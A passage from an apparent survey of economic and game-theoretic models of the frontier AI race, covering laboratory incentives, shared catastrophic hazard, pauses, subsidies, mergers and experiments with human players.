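In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan assumes instead that each added laboratory brings its own computing power. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers.

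Slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes everyone to each level for longer. V is the net amount by which the total hazard would fall if every laboratory delayed by one more month. If V is 8.3 per cent a month, the extra month lowers the total hazard by 0.083, which would reduce a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe to about 73 per cent.

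Suppose that three laboratories will each have a business worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and that one of them will also win a prize worth 3. Each then expects 2. A laboratory that alone takes a month longer has to weigh three things:

- It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it the discount rate, r. Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month.
- It is less likely to win the prize. The odds follow the logit rule, and each month of delay divides a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures decisiveness. With κ = 0.075, the chance of winning falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent, which costs the laboratory 2.5 per cent of what it expected. In general the cost is κ(n − 1)π/n, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Here π is 3/(3 + 3), or one half.
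- The total hazard falls, but only by V/n, because its rivals have not slowed down.

The laboratory is indifferent when V/n = r + κ(n − 1)π/n. Multiplying by n gives the condition at which racing stops:

V = nr + κ(n − 1)π

With three laboratories, V has to reach 8.3 per cent a month before any of them would slow down. If a common rule held all three to the same research share, they would arrive together and nobody's odds would change. The industry would then slow down until V fell to r, which is 0.25 per cent.

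| | Required V, per month | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The research shares differ far more than the dates do, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. A laboratory that researches slowly therefore has much better equipment by the time it reaches the later stages. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end of the takeoff period by only four months.

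These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The three laboratories, the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on research and chose κ to produce that result, so the model can't be evidence for it. Gan also assumed the size of the prize. The model can be used to work out how behaviour changes from that starting point, but the results are sensitive to κ. If the contest were half as decisive, three laboratories would spend 8 per cent on research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent, lower than for two laboratories in the table. A wrong guess about decisiveness can therefore change the estimated risk as much as adding a laboratory.

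If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 per cent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes three laboratories choose the assumed 50 per cent, because discounting and neglecting their rivals' losses would already make them go faster than that.

The number of laboratories also affects what one of them can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if a firm can commit to caution. In Gan's model with n laboratories, when one slows slightly from an equal position, its rivals follow only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times each laboratory's guaranteed business. Otherwise they speed up. The condition always holds with two laboratories, but with five the prize must be worth more than 15 times each laboratory's guaranteed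 business. If one of three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the others reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57 per cent, which achieves about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring.

### When each laboratory brings its own danger

The table for two, three and four laboratories relies on the odd assumption that a fixed total hazard is divided among them, so a newcomer makes each existing laboratory's technology less dangerous. Gan assumes this to isolate the change in incentives, but the assumption also creates much of that change, because a laboratory in a larger field can remove a smaller share of the danger by slowing down.

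He therefore also considers laboratories that each carry a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the original total. The condition then becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(n − 1)π/n

The required V is 7.5 per cent with two laboratories, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. It falls after three because each new laboratory has a business of its own to protect, so the prize makes up less of what each laboratory stands to gain. Five laboratories would each choose the same research share as two, but together they would create two and a half times the hazard. In Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, the overall risk rises with each added laboratory. He notes that this is a numerical result and may not hold for other values.

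More contenders can therefore affect the danger in two ways. First, they can change how bold each contender is. A contender becomes bolder if a larger field leaves it responsible for a smaller share of the danger, but it can become more careful if it stays responsible for the same amount. Second, each extra contender may be another source of accidents. If laboratories each have an independent 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is 77 per cent with five laboratories and 60 per cent with ten. Polborn's model leaves out this second effect because all its technologies fail at the same unknown threshold, so another equally bold contender adds no risk.

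### If nobody can get ahead

Gan finds that complete openness would have the same effect as a common rule. If every laboratory publishes its discoveries about capabilities at once, all of them always have the same technology, and no laboratory can improve its chance of winning by doing more research. A laboratory that slows down delays everyone's technology, so its research affects the shared hazard and the shared arrival date in the same proportion. Each laboratory therefore weighs V against r alone, and average research falls to 0.06 per cent.

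Removing the prize for speed would achieve less, because laboratories with separate technologies would still ignore most of the danger they created for others. They would stop at V = nr, with research at 0.33 per cent and a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Even a short delay in publication would give the discoverer a head start, and a laboratory could keep its best work to itself. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would also read what the laboratories published. The laboratories in the model also cannot change their spending on safety. If laboratories with identical technology could still win customers by skipping tests, publishing everything might lead them to compete by cutting safety instead of through research, as the close races in the 2013 model suggest.

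### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether a government or a large supplier could make the race safer by changing the price of computing power. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends Xₚ on performance and Xₛ on safety, then

performance: p = B·Xₚ^β

odds of no disaster: s = A·Xₛ^α/p^θ

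A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how well each kind of work scales, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with odds of 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance, buys four times as much computing power for both. Its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 85 per cent if θ is 0.5, but falls to 67 per cent if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line when identical developers respond to each other, with a higher price making the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

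This answer differs from that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that the effect of extra resources depends on the number of firms. A regulator would need to know both how many firms are competing and how safety work scales, but little is known about the second. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a language model to be helpful and training it to be harmless scaled similarly with the model's size. That provides little evidence about the safety of much more powerful systems.

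A subsidy to a single developer can raise or lower the danger, depending on its size. A small subsidy may only help the developer build a more powerful and more dangerous system. A very large one leaves its rivals practically unable to compete, which is close to reducing the number of contenders to one. The favoured developer can then concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. This result depends on the prize having a fixed value in the model. A developer that also wanted better performance for its own sake might spend the subsidy on that instead.

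If the subsidy is moderate, the best recipient depends on θ and on who can cause a disaster. When every developer adds an independent risk and θ is low, helping the less productive developer is safer, because a wider gap would push it to cut corners. When θ is high, helping the more productive developer is safer, because it then faces less pressure from its less productive rival, but giving no subsidy may be even safer.

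Helping the more cautious developer is not always wise either. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer wrongly believes that safety is very easy, a subsidy should go to its rival. But if the developers differ in how much they fear a disaster, subsidizing the less fearful one is often better. If it fell behind, it would cut its precautions to keep up, whereas the more fearful developer wouldn't cut them much. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on a computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them. Their analysis mostly covers two developers, neither of which can leave the race.

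### Should there be fewer developers?

The case for merging developers or limiting their number is strongest if the industry's resources are fixed, since fewer firms then spend less on speed. It is also strong if each developer is a separate source of accidents.

Not all the models describe a merger, however. When Gan compares three laboratories with two, the third laboratory's computing power disappears, whereas a merged company would keep it. By Gan's formula, a laboratory with twice the computing power and an unchanged research share would get through the takeoff period in 14 months instead of 18. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary to help laboratories share computing power and data. Laboratories would pay a fee set to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress.

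A policy of consolidation might also increase the danger if it stopped at two developers. In Polborn's model a single developer is the safest, but two are more dangerous than three or ten. Competition law might well allow mergers until two companies were left, then block the merger that would create a monopoly.

A monopolist would not necessarily take enough care either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a single firm releases a risky product at the right time only if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it captures. If it would have to pay for a tenth of the damage from an accident, for example, it would choose the right time only if its customers gained nine times as much from a safe product as it earned.

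In the same paper, competition can lead two firms to release products earlier or later than would maximize their joint profit. Releases come too early when the first firm to enter gains a large advantage. They can come too late when the firms' technologies are similar and private testing reveals little, because each firm would like the other to find out whether the product is safe. Suppose an early release would cost a firm 10 on average but teach both firms something worth 8 to each. Separate firms would each wait, but a joint owner would go ahead because the lesson is worth 16 in total. A merger would correct both errors, so it could make some releases earlier. This argument applies only to products that a firm can safely withdraw after a failure.

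Relying on a few AI systems creates another danger. Choi and colleagues point out that a fault in one widely used system could disrupt banks or hospitals everywhere at once. Mergers would increase this danger if they also reduced the number of different systems in use. A merged company might also charge more and have more power over governments and customers. Gan's calculations leave out prices, customers' gains and any losses that a catastrophe would cause outside the laboratories.

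Judging by his figures, the number of laboratories may be the wrong thing to regulate. Removing one of three laboratories lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. Requiring all three to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety lowers it to 54 per cent, even though they respond by racing faster. A common limit on research lowers it to 6 per cent without closing any laboratory. An agreement on audits alone, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, would leave each laboratory free to choose its speed.

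A common limit needs enforcement, because each laboratory would gain by secretly going faster. As an agreement between competitors, it may also raise antitrust concerns. Gan argues that the law should treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he acknowledges that his model does not prove an exemption would be harmless.

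## Why do contenders keep going when all would rather stop?

In most of the safety races covered so far, each contender decides once how much risk to take. But a firm developing a dangerous technology can stop partway and keep selling what it has already built. Two firms may both carry on even though each would prefer that neither did.

Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The shared hazard depends only on the frontier, which is the level of the more advanced firm, and lasts only while the frontier is moving. It is as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of technology, and any level the firms have already passed without disaster is safe.

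In one of their examples, a firm's profit is its market share times a prize that grows by 10 per cent with each year of its own work. Shares follow the logit rule with a decisiveness of 1. The hazard starts at 20 per cent a year and grows by 40 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. (All these rates compound continuously.)

If the firms advance together, each keeps half the market and its profit grows by only 10 per cent a year. This does not justify a hazard of 20 per cent, so both do best if neither starts. But a firm that advances while its rival stands still also gains market share, and at first its profit grows by 60 per cent a year. If neither advances, the outcome is worth 10 years of initial profit to each firm. If only B advances, it stops after 1.2 years, and the outcome is worth 12.6 years of initial profit to B and 3.7 to A.

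### How far does the frontier go?

A firm whose rival has stopped will continue as long as its own progress raises its profit at a faster rate than the hazard. When the firms are level after t years, these rates are equal if

0.1 + 1/2 = 0.2·exp(0.4t), so t = 2.7 years

Suppose both firms have reached this ceiling and A stops. B would gain too little from continuing alone, so it stops at once. A can therefore end the danger by stopping, and has no reason to go on. Before the ceiling, B would keep going and pull ahead if A stopped, so A could not end the danger this way.

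The frontier also has a floor, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In the example the floor is 1.2 years. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the frontier reaches at least the floor and never passes the ceiling. The chance of disaster is therefore between 27 and 63 per cent, although both firms would have preferred no risk. In one equilibrium both firms go to the ceiling, an outcome worth 5.6 to each.

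Doubling the contest's decisiveness raises the ceiling to 4.3 years. One firm may then stop well before the other, but both still stop before the ceiling.

The argument for the ceiling extends to any number of firms, by the same backward reasoning as in the earlier three-firm example, but the ceiling may change with the number of firms. The table applies the same logit rule to more firms, a calculation that Fudenberg and Koh do not make.

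| Number of firms | Ceiling, in years | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 76% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 83% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 86% |

A firm with a small share of the market has more to gain by getting ahead, so adding firms raises the ceiling, though most of the increase comes from the second firm. A longer chain of reasoning is also more likely to break down, since each of ten firms must trust all the others to follow the argument.

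The ceiling also depends on the hazard ending when the firms stop. If it stayed at its latest level for ever afterwards, a firm would stop only when the growth of its profit fell below λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ its rate of increase and r the discount rate. In the example this expression never exceeds 0.4, while firms that are level with each other gain at a rate of 0.6, so there would be no ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms already facing a severe permanent hazard have little left to protect, so they may race for longer.

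### Why each firm wants to stop second

Suppose now that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to the hazard its rival creates.

Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows what this costs. Each year of work raises a firm's own profit by 50 per cent and lowers its rival's by 25 per cent. The hazard is 100 per cent a year, which means that disaster comes after one year on average, and the discount rate is again 10 per cent. The firms would do best to stop immediately. If news of a stop takes two years on average, the payoffs in years of current profit are:

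- 10 to each firm if both stop now
- 5.5 to a firm that continues until it learns that its rival has stopped, if the rival stops now
- 3.2 to a firm that stops now while its rival waits for the news
- 1.2 to each firm if neither ever stops

Each firm would rather stop first than race for ever, but would prefer to stop second. If the average delay were more than 15 years, stopping first would no longer be worthwhile, and racing until disaster struck would be an equilibrium for both firms. The limit is this high because the technology is so dangerous; at a lower hazard of 60 per cent a year, it falls to seven years.

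When news travels fast, a firm gains little by holding out, so the frontier cannot go far past the ceiling. By the paper's formula, the average overshoot is at most 15 days if news takes a day to spread, and at most five months if it takes a week.

A firm that stops is still exposed to the shared hazard, so this contest resembles the version of Klemperer and Bulow's war of attrition in which firms keep paying after they quit. This suggests that a crowded AI race might not thin out as a crowded market does, though that is an interpretation and not a result from the paper. The comparison is imperfect because a firm that stops in this contest keeps some of its profit, and news that it has stopped may persuade the others to stop too.

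### How much trust does stopping require?

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop. In the same example, suppose each firm has some chance of being stubborn, as in Levin's war of attrition, and is otherwise reasonable, with the payoffs just described.

A reasonable firm that expects a reasonable rival to stop now can either stop too or wait for confirmation. Compared with waiting, stopping gains it 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 if the rival is reasonable. If the rival is stubborn, stopping loses it about 0.44, because it falls behind in a race that continues anyway. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability that the rival is reasonable is at least about 9 per cent (odds of 0.44/4.5).

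Stopping first, with no expectation that the rival will stop at the same moment, requires more trust. The gain over racing for ever is now only about 2.1 when the rival is reasonable, and the loss is the same. The required probability is 17 per cent. These two figures divide the possibilities into three zones:

- **Below 9 per cent:** no firm ever stops, in any equilibrium.
- **From 9 to 17 per cent:** reasonable firms may all stop at once, but they may also race until disaster.
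- **Above 17 per cent:** a race between two reasonable firms can still go on for ever, but this becomes unlikely as trust grows. If each firm has a 50 per cent chance of being reasonable, the probability is at most 4.4 per cent.

These figures are so low because the hazard is extreme. If the hazard were 60 per cent a year, the middle zone would vanish and firms would always race when a rival had less than a 38 per cent chance of being reasonable.

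Faster news can make stopping harder. If that chance is 8.3 per cent, reasonable firms can agree to stop together when news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive. If it arrives sooner, each would rather wait for confirmation, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about seven months.

Trust between reasonable firms also does not stop a stubborn one, which continues until disaster strikes. If each firm independently has a 90 per cent chance of being reasonable, the chance that all are reasonable is 81 per cent with two firms, 59 per cent with five and 35 per cent with ten.

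### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, allows firms to slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is a hazard only while the frontier is above the level that safety research has reached, so the hazard continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

The firms can race at top speed or keep pace with safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profit, β the rate at which it lowers its rival's, and λ the hazard above the safe level, which is constant in the simplest case. If both firms start at the safe level, their payoffs in years of current profit are

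Both keep pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Suppose that α is 0.3, β is 0.2, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 15 per cent. Keeping pace is then worth 10 to each firm. Racing is worth less if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5 per cent a year here. If λ is below 5 per cent, keeping pace for ever is not an equilibrium, because either firm could do better by racing, however its rival responded.

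Racing can still be an equilibrium at a higher hazard. A leader whose rival never slows down can stay at the safe level only until the rival catches up. Because the rival doesn't slow down in return, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth, or 15 per cent a year. Racing and keeping pace are therefore both equilibria when the hazard is between 5 and 15 per cent. At 10 per cent, racing is worth only 6.7 to each firm, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Above 15 per cent, a leader would slow down even if its rival never did, so keeping pace is the only equilibrium.

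Faster safety research lowers both limits. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 2 and 6 per cent, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 10 per cent. The model covers only two firms. With more, each would benefit from several rivals slowing down, so keeping pace together would probably become more attractive. A leader would have the same reason to race as before, so the range of hazards at which either equilibrium is possible would then be wider.

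The firms can also wait too long to pause. At a hazard of 10 per cent, two tied firms will pause if they are less than 1.6 years of full-speed work beyond the safe level. If they are further beyond it, the pause would have to last more than 3.2 years, and they would rather race for ever.

Secrecy is another obstacle. If each firm sees its rival's models only when they are deployed, some time after they are built, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With a hazard of 10 per cent, keeping pace remains an equilibrium for delays of up to 5.8 years. With a hazard of 6 per cent, the limit is about one year. The paper suggests that outside evaluators such as METR, an organization that tests AI models, could shorten this delay by working inside the companies. The model assumes that a system is harmless until its release, which seems doubtful for systems that a laboratory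 already uses in its own research.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that when α exceeds r + λ, as it does here at a hazard of 10 per cent, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the safe level than by keeping pace with each other. A deal that benefits both firms may therefore still endanger everyone else.

### Does the size of the disaster matter?

In both of these models, a greater hazard generally makes firms more willing to hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, David Tan argues instead that the harm from a shared disaster does not affect the decision to wait, because a contender suffers that harm whether it deploys the technology itself or lets a rival do so.

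A simple game, which is not Tan's own model, shows when this is true. Two firms each choose whether to deploy a technology or wait. If both deploy, each is equally likely to be first, and only the first deployment matters. That deployment has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, in which each firm loses 500. If there is no disaster, the firm that deployed first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. The table shows one firm's expected payoff.

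| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0 | −150 |
| Firm deploys | −80 | −115 |

If the rival is sure to deploy, the firm does better by 35 if it deploys too. The difference would still be 35 if a disaster meant a loss of 5,000, because the risk is the same whether or not the firm deploys (Tan's cancellation). But if the rival waits, the firm can avoid the risk altogether by waiting too, so the size of the loss matters a great deal.

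Tan assumes that the race is already under way, that rivals will keep going whatever a contender does, and that second place is worth almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a firm that stops keeps earning, and its rival can see it stop and respond. The two results are compatible because Tan takes the rival's behaviour as given, while Fudenberg and Koh study how to change it.

Tan recommends making developers liable for disasters and sharing the prize with the loser. Both would reduce the advantage of deploying first, which is all that affects a developer's decision because the shared cost cancels out. He argues that liability would deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction, because developers can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable.

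### What if there are more than two?

The cancellation also holds with n contenders if at least one rival is certain to deploy and the danger does not depend on who goes first. The first condition is more plausible with more contenders, since a single rival is enough to meet it.

The next table uses an extended version of the simple game to show how sure a firm must be that each rival will wait before it is willing to wait too. Enmity is 0.17 if losing safely carries no penalty and 0.33 if the penalty is 100.

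| Number of contenders | Required probability, enmity 0.17 | Required probability, enmity 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 47% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 86% | 91% |

Waiting together is an equilibrium in every row, but it requires far more confidence in a large or hostile field.

The cancellation fails if each deployment brings a separate danger. Suppose both firms' technologies come into use and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A firm that deploys after its rival raises the total risk from 30 to 51 per cent. Its payoff is then about −231, compared with −150 if it waits. Tan's result therefore holds only if a disaster is equally likely however many contenders deploy.

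### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each contender does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. In a coordination problem, a contender prefers to stop if the others stop and to race if they race. Policy to end a race that is a coordination problem need only make contenders confident that the others will stop, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it must also provide penalties or rewards.

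The simple game with two firms can be a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on the disaster cost. With a cost of 500, it is a coordination problem. With a cost of 200, deploying alone would be worth 10, so a firm would deploy even if its rival waited, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one type to the other at a cost of about 233. A greater fear of losing increases how much a firm must trust its rival before it will wait, but it does not change this threshold, because a firm that deploys alone cannot lose to a rival.

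Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also found that the race becomes a coordination problem when the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins. The distinction is fair, but a race that has begun can still become a coordination problem if contenders can see each other stop.

The same race may also change from one kind of game to the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's first example, the firms begin close to a prisoner's dilemma, because either gains by advancing alone. Once they reach the ceiling, each wants to stop if the other does. An agreement might therefore need penalties early on but only good monitoring later, when the firms would already have taken much of the risk.

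Public statements are poor evidence of which game the contenders are in. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. But a contender in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a pause by everyone to a race, and would then break an agreement to pause.

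A laboratory's behaviour once it knows that its rivals have stopped would be more revealing. If it speeds up or secretly continues, that suggests a prisoner's dilemma. If reliable inspections alone make laboratories slow down, that suggests a coordination problem. Their response to bad news about safety would also help to test Tan's argument, which implies that even a serious accident won't slow the race as long as only the winner gets the prize.

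The contenders may expect different payoffs because they disagree about the danger. Suppose that in the simple game firm A puts the chance of disaster at 30 per cent and firm B puts it at 5 per cent. B expects to gain 70 by deploying alone, so it will deploy whatever A does. A would have waited if B shared its fears, but A knows that B does not, so it deploys too. The more contenders there are, the more likely that at least one is as confident as B.

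## How do simulated populations, people and AI models play these races?

The models described so far assume that contenders work out their best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. Real contenders may instead copy whatever seems to work, or react to a rival's last move. Researchers have studied this behaviour with simulated players, paid volunteers and, most recently, language models.

### Populations that copy success

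Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which two firms need W rounds of safe work to reach a prize B. Safe work costs c a round. Unsafe work costs nothing and is s times as fast, but a firm that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The firms also share a market worth b each round, in proportion to their speeds. If nobody monitors safety, a firm's average earnings per round are:

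| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Firm is unsafe | (1 − p)·(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p)·(sB/(2W) + b/2) |

Suppose that the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and p is 60 per cent. The firms then face a prisoner's dilemma. Two safe firms earn 51 each per round and two unsafe firms earn 31 each, but when an unsafe firm races a safe one, the unsafe firm earns 61 and the safe firm earns 0.6.

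Each simulated player follows a fixed strategy instead of reasoning about the race. From time to time, one player compares its earnings with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β·d)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly earnings influence copying. Occasionally a player tries a strategy at random. In the long run, the population is mostly safe if safety earns more on average against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

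In a short race, the prize is so large that b and c hardly matter. The table then gives two conditions:

Everyone earns more if all are safe: p > 1 − 1/s

Safe play spreads: p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would earn more if all played safe. A third strategy, which starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, makes little difference, because an unsafe rival gains enough of a lead in the first round to win.

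Han and colleagues find that when the risk p is below 33 per cent, the players do best if all of them are unsafe, and they warn against regulation that would prevent this. The result depends on measuring earnings per round, which makes a prize won in 67 rounds worth 1.5 times as much as the same prize won in 100. If only total earnings mattered, two unsafe firms would share the same prize as two safe ones but bear an extra risk, so safety would be better for both at any p above zero.

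Adding teams doesn't change the first limit but raises the second to 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where N is the number of teams and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if every other team is safe too, which is less likely with more teams. The table applies this formula with s = 1.5. It also separates prisoner's dilemmas from coordination problems, a distinction Han and colleagues do not make.

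| Number of teams | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination problem, but unsafe play spreads | Safe play spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | p from 33% to 67% | 67% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 3 | 33% to 78% | 78% to 88% | Above 88% |
| 5 | 33% to 87% | 87% to 94% | Above 94% |
| 10 | 33% to 93% | 93% to 98% | Above 98% |

With ten teams, safe play would spread by imitation only if unsafe firms were almost certain to be ruined. These limits barely change if the setback also hits safe rivals, because a safe firm with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little left to lose.

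### When safe play spreads too far

In a very long race, the yearly business matters more than the distant prize, and the opposite problem can arise. Suppose that an unsafe firm has a 50 per cent chance of exposure in each round. An exposed firm sells nothing in that round, and a rival that escapes exposure takes the whole market. With p = 20 per cent and the other values as before, earnings per round are:

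| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Firm is unsafe | 0.96 | 1.2 |

Each firm earns more by being safe whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both were unsafe than if both were safe. Exposing an unsafe firm mostly moves customers to its rival, whereas safety work costs both firms money. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. But they count only the developers' earnings, and harm to customers or bystanders could easily reverse the conclusion.

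Han and colleagues also find this problem when nobody monitors safety. Conditional players spread once p is above 25 per cent, although unsafe play is better for everyone up to 50 per cent. This seems to come from an inconsistency in the payoffs. A conditional player that meets an unsafe rival is itself unsafe from the second round on, but its payoff does not include the risk of a setback. If it did, both limits would be 50 per cent. The two limits also coincide in a variant where setbacks hit both players, because the conditional player then bears the risk.

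### A few well-connected firms

In these simulations, every player is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places players on networks, where they race against and copy only their neighbours. The results barely change on a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours. On a scale-free network, where most players have few connections and a few have very many, unsafe play becomes much rarer in short races but doesn't disappear.

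The likely reason is that a hub's neighbours copy it. In the short race with p = 50 per cent, a hub with 20 safe neighbours earns about 1,500 a round from the prizes if it is unsafe and about 1,000 if it is safe. But the neighbours of a successful unsafe hub soon become unsafe too, and its earnings then fall to 750, below the 1,000 that a safe hub with safe neighbours continues to earn.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some of the best-connected players, or hubs, always play safe. In short races, this sharply reduced unsafe play in the rest of the population. In long races, converting only the largest hub, one player in a thousand, was usually enough to make everyone play safe, even when the players would have earned more by taking risks.

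This is consistent with the finding that larger fields are more dangerous, because a hub with 20 neighbours runs 20 separate races for 20 separate prizes, whereas the teams in the N-player race all compete for one prize. The network model might suit a large company that sells AI products in many markets, but not a race to build the first superintelligence. The benefit also disappears if the model divides each player's earnings by its number of neighbours, so it depends on hubs being much richer than everyone else.

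### What people spend and when they quit

Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, had groups of four to twelve people play an all-pay auction repeatedly and found that they bid far too much. In theory, average total spending does not depend on the number of equal bidders, but in the early rounds it depended strongly on that number. This effect faded after a few rounds, but the overbidding persisted.

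Other experimenters have found that most bids in all-pay auctions are either very low or very high. People may bid this way if they are cautious about gains but take risks to avoid a loss. Some would then stay out, while others who expect to lose money would bid high, hoping to get it back. Overspending is also common in Tullock contests. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) varied the number of contenders in these contests and found that people in larger groups made choices further from the most profitable ones.

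A larger contest affects people differently depending on their skill. In *Grading on a Curve, and other Effects of Group Size*, Andreoni and Brownback compared auctions with two bidders and one prize to auctions with 20 bidders and ten prizes. Half the bidders won in both cases, but in the larger auctions people with low skill tried less hard and people with high skill tried harder. A weak bidder with only one rival may happen to face someone even weaker, but among 20 bidders they can be fairly sure of ranking in the bottom half.

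Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007), in *Less fighting than expected*, found that people bid too much in all-pay auctions but gave up too soon in wars of attrition. In theory, contenders should be prepared to pay much more in a war of attrition, so people evidently distinguish less between the two games than theory predicts. The evidence on early quitting is mixed. In an experiment on firms leaving an overcrowded market, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013) found that people left at about the time theory predicted, and that the less efficient firm usually went first.

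In Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment, followers instead quit too late. Perhaps people give up more easily when they can see each extra minute costing them money than when they are still making progress, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

### An AI race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the 2019 race on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, which gives an average of nine rounds.

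In each round, each player got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. Only the winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its points from the race. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

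In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time from the second round on, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted, before collecting data, that people would play more safely at 90 per cent. A test of the participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 64 per cent of choices were Unsafe. The difference from the other treatments is about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. It is also hard to interpret, because Fernández Domingos and Han added this treatment after seeing the first results and recruited its participants later. Of these participants, 69 per cent were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the treatment with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis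 controls for nationality and other characteristics.

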